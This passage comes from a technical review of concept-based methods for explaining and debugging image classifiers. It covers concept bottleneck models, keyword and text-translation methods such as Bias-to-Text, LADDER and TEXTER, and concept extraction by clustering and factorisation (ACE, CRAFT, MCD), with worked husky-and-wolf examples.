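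Generating a set on a desktop computer took 5 to 10 minutes. One generator was a paid service, which cost about $150, including the edited class images. At this price, generated images are useful for a first look at many concepts, but an investigator should repeat any important result with photographs. The experiment covered everyday objects and textures, so it is not evidence about specialised concepts such as signs of disease.

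### Building the concepts into the classifier

All these methods try to find a concept in a classifier that was trained without labels for it. A concept bottleneck model avoids this search because it first predicts a fixed list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that almost any neural network can be converted into such a model by making one layer output a number for each concept and training those numbers to match human labels.

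This gives the user direct control. In an invented example, a bottleneck model separates wolves from huskies using three concepts. It multiplies each concept's value by a weight, sums the results and adds 0.5. A positive total means "wolf". The input photograph shows a husky in snow, its collar half hidden by fur.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | After correcting the collar |
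|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Blue eyes | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Snow | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total with 0.5 added | | | +0.7 (wolf) | −2.0 (husky) |

A user who spots the collar changes its value from 0.1 to 1, and the answer becomes "husky". If the user instead sets snow to 0 and leaves the collar alone, the total is −0.2, so the model called this dog a wolf only because of the snow. But if a curled tail distinguishes the husky, the user cannot enter it, because tails are not on the list.

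Koh and colleagues tested these corrections on knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 with a typical error of just over 0.4, about the same as a standard network. Supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The best bottleneck model there was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. A program supplied the true values, so these results assume a user who makes no mistakes.

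*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one concept to the caption from which a model predicts the class raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes it most often got wrong. But the added concept was the top one for the correct class, so choosing it required knowing the answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a control that shuffles which concept name goes with which of the model's numbers, while keeping the number of corrections the same. It concludes that the benefit of the corrections depends on what the concepts mean.

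Labelling takes the most work. Marking every concept in each of the 11,788 bird photographs would take about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. Koh and colleagues simplified the task by giving all birds of a species the same labels, which are wrong for any bird that differs from the majority. Concept labels can partly make up for this work by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the X-rays, a bottleneck model matched a standard network with only about a quarter of the data.

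The other drawback is retraining, which takes extra work and produces a different classifier, whose concepts are not evidence about what the old one relied on. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a less demanding method that keeps the existing network and uses a small labelled set to translate a user's corrections into changes in the network's activations.

### When the named concepts are not what they seem

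Sinha and Zhang list five weaknesses of bottleneck models with labelled concepts. The first is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the class that has nothing to do with the concept. In the husky example, the model could learn to output 0.9 for snow when the tail is straight and 0.8 when it is curled. Both values indicate snow, but the difference would help the model identify the animal.

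Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept as

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I(\hat c, y)$ is the information that the predicted value gives about the class, $I(c, y)$ is the information in the true label, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. They found almost no leakage in models that pass on only yes or no, and more in models that pass on graded values. Sinha and Zhang report the opposite from an earlier study. The new measurements cover more models, but they consider one concept at a time and would miss information that several yes-or-no values carry only in combination.

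One dataset in *CBM-Bench* shows how large leakage can be. It has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concept labels identifies the class only about 12% of the time. The yes-or-no models reached 9% to 10% accuracy, but the graded models reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must have come from something other than which concepts were present. Their concept values would badly mislead a user who read them as an explanation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that bottleneck models trained on random words still do much better than chance.

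The second weakness is that a model may predict a concept without using the part of the image that shows it. Sinha and Zhang cite evidence that bottleneck models still predict concepts when the relevant part of the image is covered. Alshami and colleagues tested models on artificial birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models identified the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is below chance, although most of them had a concept accuracy of about 95% on ordinary photographs. They may have identified the species first and then predicted its usual attributes, which reverses the intended order. Giving every bird of a species the same concept labels would encourage this.

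The remaining weaknesses concern what happens when something changes. Bottleneck models treat concepts as independent even when they are related, so correcting one does not update the others. Small, deliberate changes to an image can alter the predicted concepts while leaving the class the same. Corrections also have uneven effects, and some sets of corrected concepts do not fix the prediction at all. Training partly explains this. Koh and colleagues' joint method minimises

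$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j},$$

where each $L$ is an error and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. When they made $\lambda$ very small on the X-rays, supplying the true concept values made the grades slightly worse.

Bottleneck models can also rely on spurious signals. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models misclassified about 48% of the test images, compared with 63% for the standard network. They relied less on the background than the standard network did, but still made far more mistakes than on ordinary photographs.

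### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Some bottleneck models don't need human concept labels. Label-free CBM takes its concepts from a language model and uses a vision-language model to match them to images. Others use features extracted from an existing classifier. The Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) learns its own concepts during training. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) train it to predict the class and reconstruct the image from a small number of concepts, each of which should be active in only some images.

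LCBM represents each concept as a list of 128 numbers and compares this list with a learned prototype to determine whether the concept is present. The class score is the sum of the weights of the concepts that are present. These weights are calculated from the 128 numbers, so the same concept can have a different weight in each image.

With only 30 concepts for 200 classes of everyday images, LCBM was right 57.8% of the time, about the same as a standard network and well above the 43.1% of Label-free CBM. On skin lesions, LCBM reached 81.8% while Label-free CBM reached only 46.0%, perhaps because the vision-language model contained too little information about the subject. The paper reports that accuracy falls by no more than 1% to 2% compared with a standard network, but its results for birds show a drop of 7.4 points with one of the two networks tested.

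LCBM can use a broader range of concepts but gives people less control over them. For example, it found a concept that groups images with white backgrounds, which nobody had listed, and used it to recognise a rat. An investigator would want to know about this kind of dependence. As with other exploratory methods, people still have to name the concepts, and the one a user cares about may be missing. The flexible weights also make the effect of a correction harder to predict than in the husky example. LCBM explains only its own predictions, whereas ACE can explain an existing classifier.

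### Checks before trusting a concept set

The easiest way to check a CAV is to rank a new set of images by how closely their activations match it. The investigator can then inspect the middle of the ranking as well as the top, because the extreme examples at the top may hide a problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers often examine directions found without labels but rarely question those that already have a name.

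For snow, the collection should include images of white fur, salt flats and overcast beaches. If these rank highly, the investigator can add similar images to the contrast set and retrain the CAV. Each class should also contribute the same number of concept images, as *Robust Semantic Interpretability* recommends. Otherwise, a snow set full of wolves may produce a CAV that partly represents wolves.

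Comparing the CAVs of related concepts also helps. The CAVs for snow and ice should be more similar than those for snow and sand, though Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma results show that even opposite concepts can have similar CAVs. The investigator should then repeat the whole test with snow pictures from a different source. If the two TCAV scores disagree, at least one set of pictures is not measuring the concept it is labelled with, and neither score should be reported as a finding about snow.

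A bottleneck model also needs to be checked against a version whose final step is trained on the true concept labels alone. If the full model is much more accurate than that version, it is using information that is not on the concept list.

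## Describing a classifier's errors and decisions in words

An investigator who doesn't know which concepts to test could look for candidates in the output of a captioning model. If it captions a photograph "a dog standing in the snow", then snow is worth testing. But the captioning model has no information about the classifier, so the caption would be the same whether the classifier mistook the dog for a wolf because of the snow or because of its pointed ears. The caption also includes much that the classifier doesn't use, and it may omit the detail that decided the answer.

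A description in words explains a classifier only if it depends on something the classifier did. Some methods therefore describe only the images the classifier gets wrong, while others translate its activations into text.

### Keywords from misclassified images

Bias-to-Text, described in the first section, looks for recurring words in captions of misclassified images. Kim, Mo and colleagues usually apply it to one class at a time, using a program that extracts up to 20 keywords or short phrases from the captions. Many of these are useless. For example, "bird" will appear in the captions of any set of bird pictures.

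To filter the keywords, the researchers use CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. The cosine similarity between two embeddings indicates how well a phrase fits an image. The score of a keyword $a$ is

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the misclassified and correctly classified images of the class, and sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and those images.

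In an invented example, a classifier mistakes some huskies for wolves, and the captions of those huskies yield three keywords.

| Keyword | Similarity to misclassified huskies | Similarity to correctly classified huskies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.26 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| dog | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| sofa | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

The investigator would keep "snow" and drop the other two. The keyword describes where the classifier fails, but not necessarily what it relies on. The score would be positive whether the classifier treats snow as a sign of wolves or indoor scenes as a sign of huskies.

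### What the keywords revealed

Kim, Mo and colleagues applied the method to several datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and Dollar Street shows household objects from countries with different incomes. The published scores appear to be multiplied by 100, since a difference between two cosine similarities cannot exceed 2.

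| Dataset and class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the class | Accuracy for images with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | man | 1.22 | 86% | 38% |
| Waterbirds, landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 90% | 44% |
| Dollar Street, wardrobe | cave | 1.83 | 61% | 0% |
| ImageNet, horizontal bar | playground | 5.09 | 71% | 10% |
| ImageNet, ant | flower | 1.03 | 30% | 21% |

The first two rows show known faults. The other rows are more interesting because nobody had listed caves or playgrounds beforehand. The researchers explain that wardrobes in low-income countries often stand in dark places that resemble caves. The classifier also tended to mistake horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings.

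In the best-known example, the classifier often misclassified ants on flowers as bees, which suggests that it associated flowers with bees. However, the classifier in this test was CLIP, which chose the class name that best fitted each image. The captioning model also used CLIP embeddings, and CLIP calculated the scores, so the same error could affect all three steps. "Bee" was one of the keywords for ants, so the captioning model may have made the same mistake as the classifier. Some images may also have had the wrong label, as the researchers found with bees labelled "fly", and ants on flowers may be smaller or harder to see than other ants. Removing the flowers from the images would test more directly whether they cause the error.

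To support the score, the researchers report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they used CLIP similarity to decide which images matched, so both quantities measure whether the misclassified images fit the keyword better than the correctly classified ones do.

Two other results are more convincing. Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach" for the relevant classes, though they differed on details such as "lake". The researchers also used the keywords to divide the training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, about the same as with the true group labels, so the keywords had identified a group that mattered for accuracy.

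The method takes little compute. Captioning almost 20,000 images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and the remaining steps took less than a minute.

### Translating activations into text

Captions of misclassified images depend on the classifier only through the choice of images. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, start from the classifier's activations instead. They run a collection of images through both the classifier and CLIP, then find the linear map that best predicts CLIP's embeddings from the activations. If $f(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $c(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the same image, they choose $W$ and $b$ to minimise

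$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert W f(x) + b - c(x) \rVert^2.$$

This requires no labels. Once the map exists, the investigator can type any phrase and measure how well it matches the classifier's representation of an image. When the researchers tried "red food", for example, lobsters were among the best matches.

Moayeri and colleagues kept the map linear so that it would change the meaning of the activations as little as possible. Their tests suggest that this worked. Most of the classifiers recognised colours by name better than CLIP did, but barely beat chance on digits, where CLIP did much better. If the phrases had merely reflected what CLIP detected in the images, the classifiers should have had roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as CLIP.

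But the activations may represent snow even if the later layers don't use that information. Unlike TCAV, Text-to-Concept doesn't measure how the logit responds to a concept, so the best-fitting phrase may only describe the picture.

The investigator also has to guess which phrases to try. To avoid this, Moayeri and colleagues translated in the other direction. They took the weights that the classifier uses to compute each class's logit, mapped them into CLIP's space, and had a language model produce one word for each class. People who compared these words with images of the class judged them relevant in 92% to 95% of cases. This shows that the translation works, but a relevant word, such as "dog" for huskies, may not reveal how the classifier recognises the class.

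### From sentences to hypotheses

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, combine the translation of activations with a comparison of correct and misclassified images. They map the activations for a class into the space of a vision-language model and compute

$$\Delta = \text{average of the correct images} - \text{average of the misclassified images}.$$

This difference points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. The researchers search a collection of captions or medical reports for the 100 or 200 sentences that best match it. They give these sentences, without any images, to a language model, which proposes attributes the classifier may depend on.

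The next step is to test each proposal. Suppose a classifier looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, and the language model proposes that it relies on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. In an invented set of 100 X-rays with pneumothorax, 60 match descriptions of a chest tube and 40 do not. The classifier misses 6 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. Its error rate is 22% overall but 40% without tubes, which is consistent with the hypothesis. A classifier with this fault would be least reliable for patients who had not yet been treated.

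In the real data, many of the sentences that Ghosh and colleagues retrieved for pneumothorax mentioned chest tubes. Bias-to-Text could easily miss this fault because it takes keywords only from captions of misclassified images. If those images contain no tubes, "tube" is unlikely to appear in their captions.

Sentences can also express relations that are hard to capture in a keyword. In one artificial dataset, every image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the boxes in the other class had random positions. The language model inferred from the captions that the classifier depended on this arrangement. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model information that is stored with medical images but not normally mentioned in captions, such as the patient's age and how the file encoded brightness.

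On medical images, LADDER identified known groups of errors about 50% better than two earlier methods that cluster the images first. It also benefited from specialised resources, including radiology reports and vision-language models trained on chest X-rays or mammograms. The search can only return sentences that appear in the reports, so the choice of reports matters.

The test of each hypothesis uses the true labels to calculate error rates, but it relies on the translated activations to decide which X-rays count as having a tube. If the translation confuses tubes with other medical equipment, the investigator may find a real group of errors but give it the wrong name. Looking at the X-rays in the group should reveal the mistake.

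### Which words would change the answer

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounTEX, a method that describes in words what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. CounTEX obtains a direction for each concept by subtracting one text embedding from another. For stripes, it subtracts the embedding of "A photo of object" from that of "A photo of striped object". These text prompts replace the example images that TCAV needs to compute a CAV.

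CounTEX moves the classifier's activation into CLIP's space, adds a weighted mixture of concept directions, and moves the result back. The remaining layers of the classifier then compute a new answer:

$$\text{new answer} = g\!\left(q\!\left(p(h(x)) + \sum_i w_i v_i\right)\right).$$

Here, $h(x)$ is the original activation, $p$ and $q$ are small networks that translate into CLIP's space and back, $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $g$ is the rest of the classifier. An optimiser adjusts the weights $w_i$ until the classifier's prediction becomes the chosen class, while keeping the overall change small and most weights close to zero. A large positive weight for "water" means adding water would help change the prediction to that class.

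The researchers tried this on a photograph of a hippopotamus that a classifier had called a rhinoceros. To correct the answer, CounTEX added "water" and subtracted "field". They then used an image editor to replace the background with water, and the classifier changed its answer to "hippopotamus". Most training images of rhinoceroses showed fields, which probably caused the error. The edit is better evidence than a plausible phrase alone because it tested the explanation on the classifier itself. But this was a single image, and the classifier was built on CLIP, so it didn't need the translation networks.

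For other classifiers, the translation loses some information, and any feature it loses cannot be weighted accurately. With two common image classifiers, the squared error was 22% to 25% of the size of the original embedding for translation into CLIP's space, and 23% to 33% for translation back.

Kim, Oh and colleagues also compared CounTEX with an earlier method that derives its concept directions from example images. For each pair of classes, they checked whether the weights ranked the attributes of the target class above those of the original class. CounTEX scored higher in all six comparisons. On animal photographs with one of the classifiers, it scored 0.73 and the earlier method 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. However, the correct answers in this test were based on facts about the animals, not on what the classifier used. If a classifier recognised polar bears only by the snow, an accurate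 explanation would score lower for leaving out their white fur.

Rephrasing CounTEX's text templates hardly changed its ranking of the concepts, whereas choosing different example images often changed the earlier method's ranking considerably. CounTEX is still a named-concept method, since it only gives weights to concepts in a list. One of the lists had 1,197 concepts, and adding a concept only requires typing it.

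### Describing the features behind one decision

A classifier's activation contains more than the features behind its decision. In one example from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), a classifier recognised a cat, but the phrase that best fitted the whole activation was "cushions". Their method, TEXTER, tries to remove such irrelevant features before translating the activation into words.

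TEXTER first uses integrated gradients, the method that Visual-TCAV also uses, to calculate how much each number in the activation contributed to the class's logit. It then generates an artificial image that strongly activates the six largest contributors. The classifier processes this image, and a linear map like the one in Text-to-Concept moves the resulting activation into CLIP's space. TEXTER then returns the phrases that fit best. For the cat, one of these was "whisker spots".

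For transformers, a widely used type of neural network, TEXTER needs a sparse autoencoder to separate features that the activations mix together. A transformer assigned the artificial images to the original class 99% of the time with the autoencoder, but only 11% without it. The 99% result confirms that the artificial images contain features that favour the class, but not that the phrases describe those features correctly.

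Yamauchi and colleagues found that TEXTER's phrases fitted the artificial images better than Text-to-Concept's did, but fitted the original photographs less well. Neither result is surprising, since each method had selected its phrases to fit the images on which it did better.

A third comparison is more informative because it measured the effect on the classifier. The researchers used another model to find the part of each photograph that a phrase described, then gradually removed that part and measured the average score for the class. A lower average means that the part mattered more. For one standard classifier, the average was 0.280 with TEXTER, 0.308 with Text-to-Concept and 0.300 with phrases chosen at random from the same list. TEXTER also did best for the other four classifiers, and when the researchers instead added the parts to a blank image. Text-to-Concept often did no better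 than random phrases, which supports the claim that describing the whole activation explains a decision poorly.

TEXTER's advantage was small for some classifiers, though, and may partly reflect the choice of images. The photographs could contain several objects, and the phrase list covered every class the classifier had predicted for them, so TEXTER could gain just by choosing phrases about the right object. Yamauchi and colleagues also point out that the test works poorly when phrases refer to overlapping regions, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern". Removing the cat's body also removes its stripes, so the test cannot show which mattered.

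It's also risky to judge these explanations by how sensible they sound. For a person in a photograph with a car, Text-to-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". Yamauchi and colleagues consider TEXTER's explanation more appropriate. But the classifier might have learned to associate people with steering wheels, in which case Text-to-Concept's odd explanation would be the useful one.

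The phrase list may hide such faults. A language model writes 100 phrases about the predicted class, and a vision-language model adds 30 about the image. Both are told to list features that help identify the class. The instructions mention backgrounds, so "snow" could easily appear in the list for wolves. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is less likely to appear because it has no sensible connection with the disease.

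### Missing words and missing errors

All these methods share the vocabulary limit described in the first section. Because of it, Bias-to-Text can't be used in some specialised fields. Kim, Mo and colleagues found that their captioning model described chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose", and aerial photographs with phrases as general as "city from the air". Even a good description may be too coarse. If a classifier responds to a slight change in the grain of an X-ray, the nearest available phrase might be "blurry image", which would lead the investigator to look for the wrong fault.

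Bias-to-Text and LADDER also need the classifier to make mistakes. Suppose every wolf in the available images stands in snow and every husky stands on grass. A classifier that relies only on the ground would be right every time, leaving no misclassified images to caption or compare. Adding more images from the same source would not help. The investigator would need images of huskies in snow or wolves on grass, and may not look for them without already suspecting that the classifier relies on the ground.

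CounTEX and TEXTER can explain correct answers, so they could in principle reveal this fault. But "snow" would have to be on the list, and the investigator would have to recognise it as a problem. Each explanation covers one image, so the investigator would also need to check whether "snow" appears in the explanations for many wolf images.

### Expanding the vocabulary

One way to get better words is to train the vision-language model on the relevant subject, as MONET (2024) does for dermatology. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that MONET was trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text from textbooks and PubMed, a database of medical literature. MONET can mark which skin images show a given clinical concept without anyone labelling them first. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that dermatologists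 verified these annotations and that MONET outperformed models trained on labelled clinical images.

An investigator could use MONET to compare a skin classifier's error rates on images with and without a particular sign. This makes it practical to test many clinical terms, but someone still has to supply them. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) presents ConceptCLIP, a model that connects images with clinical concepts across a wider range of medical fields.

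Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, instead train the model that writes the descriptions, without giving it class names or labels. For each image, a vision-language model writes 16 descriptions. CLIP then scores each description $c$ by how well it fits its own image $x$ compared with the other images in a batch:

$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'}/\tau)},$$

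where $t_c$ and $v_x$ are the embeddings of the description and the image, and $\tau$ is 0.07. In an invented batch of three dogs, "a dog outdoors" has a similarity of 0.28 to every image, so the fraction is 1/3. "A grey dog with one blue eye" has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.23 to the others, which raises the fraction to 0.58. The researchers train the model to prefer descriptions with higher scores, then repeat the process for ten rounds.

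Training made the descriptions more useful. Xiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on how well each image matched the resulting concepts, and tested them on eight datasets. On galaxy images, accuracy rose from 54.1% with the concepts the model produced before training to 66.5% with those it produced afterward, even though the model had been trained only on photographs of nature. These classifiers were new ones built on the concepts, so the results don't show what an existing classifier relies on.

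Ten volunteers also preferred the new descriptions to the old ones 96% of the time. But they were following instructions to treat any information about the background as low quality, so the result is no evidence that the model would mention the snow behind a wolf. If the model were trained on wolf pictures, the scoring could even discourage it from mentioning snow, because a description of snow would fit most of the other images too.

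The most relevant experiment used skin images in which coloured patches appeared beside some benign lesions, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Without any information about the patches, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". Xiang and colleagues used these phrases to find and remove 6,463 training images, then retrained their classifier. Before retraining, adding a patch to a malignant lesion that the classifier had recognised made it give the wrong answer 74.9% of the time. Retraining reduced this to 59.9%, which is still a serious problem.

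The model could describe a fault that nobody had named for it. But the researchers chose which groups of phrases to use by ranking how well each one identified images already known to contain patches, so the experiment doesn't show that an investigator would have noticed the fault among all the other descriptions.

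## Extracting concepts from a classifier's activations

A classifier can respond to a pattern that no captioning model can name. Extraction methods look for such patterns by running an algorithm over the activations. The investigator still chooses the images, the layer and usually the number of concepts, and these choices limit what the algorithm can find.

### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one class at a time and was given 50 images per class in the paper's experiments. ACE segments each image three times, into 15 large, 50 medium and 80 small pieces, because a texture fits in a small segment but a whole object needs a large one. It resizes each segment to the classifier's input size, fills any gaps with grey, and records the activation at a chosen layer. K-means clustering then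 sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. After a clean-up, each remaining group is an extracted concept, and ACE uses its segments as the concept set for a TCAV test.

In the clean-up, ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each group, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments from fifty images. It also drops groups that are too rare. ACE keeps a group if its segments come from more than half the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. These rules exclude accidents such as a patch of grass in a single photograph. But if a hospital tag appears in 10 of 50 X-rays and fills one segment at each of the three sizes, its group has 30 segments from a fifth of the images and fails all three tests, even if the tag determined the classifier's answer in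 those 10 X-rays.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the concepts that remained. About 30 participants picked the image that didn't belong from sets of six. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled. In a second test, they compared four segments of one concept with four random segments of the same class, and found the concept's segments more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. Participants evidently found it easier to see that the segments belonged together than to agree on a name for them.

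In a network trained on ImageNet, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Nobody had suggested jerseys beforehand. The researchers then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. They also pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, which shows that scattered pieces can be enough for the network to recognize a class.

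ACE can only find concepts that occupy a group of pixels, so it can't find concepts such as the arrangement of two objects. Resizing the segments also removes information about their original size. ACE sometimes returns what looks like the same concept several times. For example, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats them as different.

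### Writing activations as sums of concepts

Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, even if the segment shows two concepts, such as a paw in the snow. Matrix factorisation can represent an activation as a mix of several concepts in different amounts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a method called ICE, and *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) develops it further. ICE analyses the activation at each position of an image, while CRAFT cuts the image into rectangular crops, which need no grey filling, and analyses one activation per crop.

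Both methods stack the activations in a table $A$, with one row per position or crop, and approximate it as

$$A \approx UW.$$

Each row of $W$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept is present in one crop. The entries of $U$ and $W$ must be zero or positive, so concepts can only add to an activation. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are in the many networks that set negative values to zero.

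In an invented example, a layer outputs three numbers and the algorithm looks for two concepts. It finds the directions $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$, which an investigator later recognises as snow and fur.

| Crop | Activation | Amount of snow | Amount of fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowbank | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Wolf's back | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paw in snow | (2, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf's face, some snow | (1, 6, 2.5) | 0.5 | 2 |

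The algorithm's only input is the activations. It alternates between improving $U$ with $W$ fixed and improving $W$ with $U$ fixed until it can no longer reduce the error. Different initial values can lead to a different answer, though Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs.

ICE normally uses the last layer before the logits, where the effect of a concept is easy to calculate. Suppose the wolf logit is a weighted sum of the three activations, with weights 1, 0.2 and 0.5. One unit of snow then adds $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ to the logit, and one unit of fur adds $3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. The logit for the paw in the snow is 3.6, and most of it comes from the snow.

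CRAFT can measure importance at earlier layers too. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and runs it through the rest of the classifier. After many repetitions, it calculates each concept's total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output that involves the concept, including its interactions with the others. For the paw, the index would be 84% for snow and 16% for fur. The index doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a concept that lowers the logit can score as highly as one that raises it.

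### What people learned from the factorised concepts

Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative factorisation with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation and allows negative amounts. They showed 157 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region matched, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

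| Network and images | Factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday objects | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Factorisation clearly beat PCA for all three networks, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA was the best of the three methods at reproducing the networks' outputs. The researchers use the example of a mouth and a pair of eyes to explain the contrast. PCA can describe both with a direction that runs from one to the other, which is mathematically efficient but doesn't correspond to anything in the picture.

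Fel and colleagues repeated the husky and wolf experiment from the first section. After the last session, participants who had trained with CRAFT predicted the classifier's answer 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for Grad-CAM, 72.7% for ACE and 62.9% without any explanation. CRAFT was designed to show what the classifier detects in an image as well as which regions it uses. On the kit foxes and red foxes, however, participants trained with CRAFT were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% for those given no explanation. Showing what is in a region evidently doesn't help if people can't see how one fox's ears differ from the other's.

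CRAFT also helped explain why a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants. Photographs of shovels often show people clearing snow, so the network may have confused the spacesuit with winter clothing. To find such concepts, Fel and colleagues select images by the class the network predicts instead of the true class. Using only correctly classified images could miss the features behind the errors.

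### Choices that hide a concept

The number of concepts matters most. If the algorithm in the snow example could return only one, it would have to merge snow and fur. Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class and found that more concepts reproduced the network's output better. But an extra concept doesn't necessarily represent the feature an investigator needs, because the algorithm minimizes the error in reproducing the activations and doesn't take the effect on the logit into account. If a collar appears in one crop out of 200, splitting fur into grey fur and white fur may reduce the error more than adding a concept for collars, even if collars have a large effect on the classifier's output.

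Using a later layer can also merge concepts, because later layers tend to combine the different features of a class. To split an unclear concept into narrower ones, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. When shown a crop and asked whether the original concept or the narrower one fitted it better, both machine-learning experts and other participants chose the narrower one about three times out of four. This helps only with concepts that the first factorisation has found, so it may not recover the collar.

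### Concepts with several directions

ICE and CRAFT assume that each concept has a single direction, but snow may have more than one. Sunlit snow might activate a layer as $(2, 0, 1)$ and shaded snow as $(1, 0, 2)$, with many mixtures in between. A method that allows one direction per concept has to combine them into one direction or report them as two concepts, which could be why ACE found three kinds of ocean.

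*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) treats a concept as a subspace, which contains several directions and all their combinations. The method first tries to write each activation as a combination of a few others, then groups activations that can be written in terms of one another. PCA finds the main directions within each group, and these define the concept. MCD keeps whatever lies outside all the concepts as a remainder.

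At the last layer, the logit is then exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, apart from a constant. MCD also measures how much the concepts cover. If $w$ contains the weights that turn the activation into a class's logit, and $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ outside every concept, the completeness score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}.$$

With the weights $(2, 1, 2)$ and concepts that cover only the first two numbers, $w^{\perp}$ is $(0, 0, 2)$ and $\eta$ is $1 - 4/9$, or about 0.56. An investigator can take a low $\eta$ as a warning that the classifier may rely on something outside the extracted concepts. ACE cannot provide this warning.

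To reach a completeness of 0.5, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 MCD concepts per class, compared with 146.7 single directions from PCA. These counts overstate MCD's advantage because each of its concepts had about 44 directions, so 4.8 of them contain more than 200. The comparison also used the PCA version of ICE, although Zhang and colleagues had found the concepts from non-negative factorisation easier to understand. MCD gives people fewer concepts to name, but one concept with 44 directions may combine several features that an investigator would want to separate.

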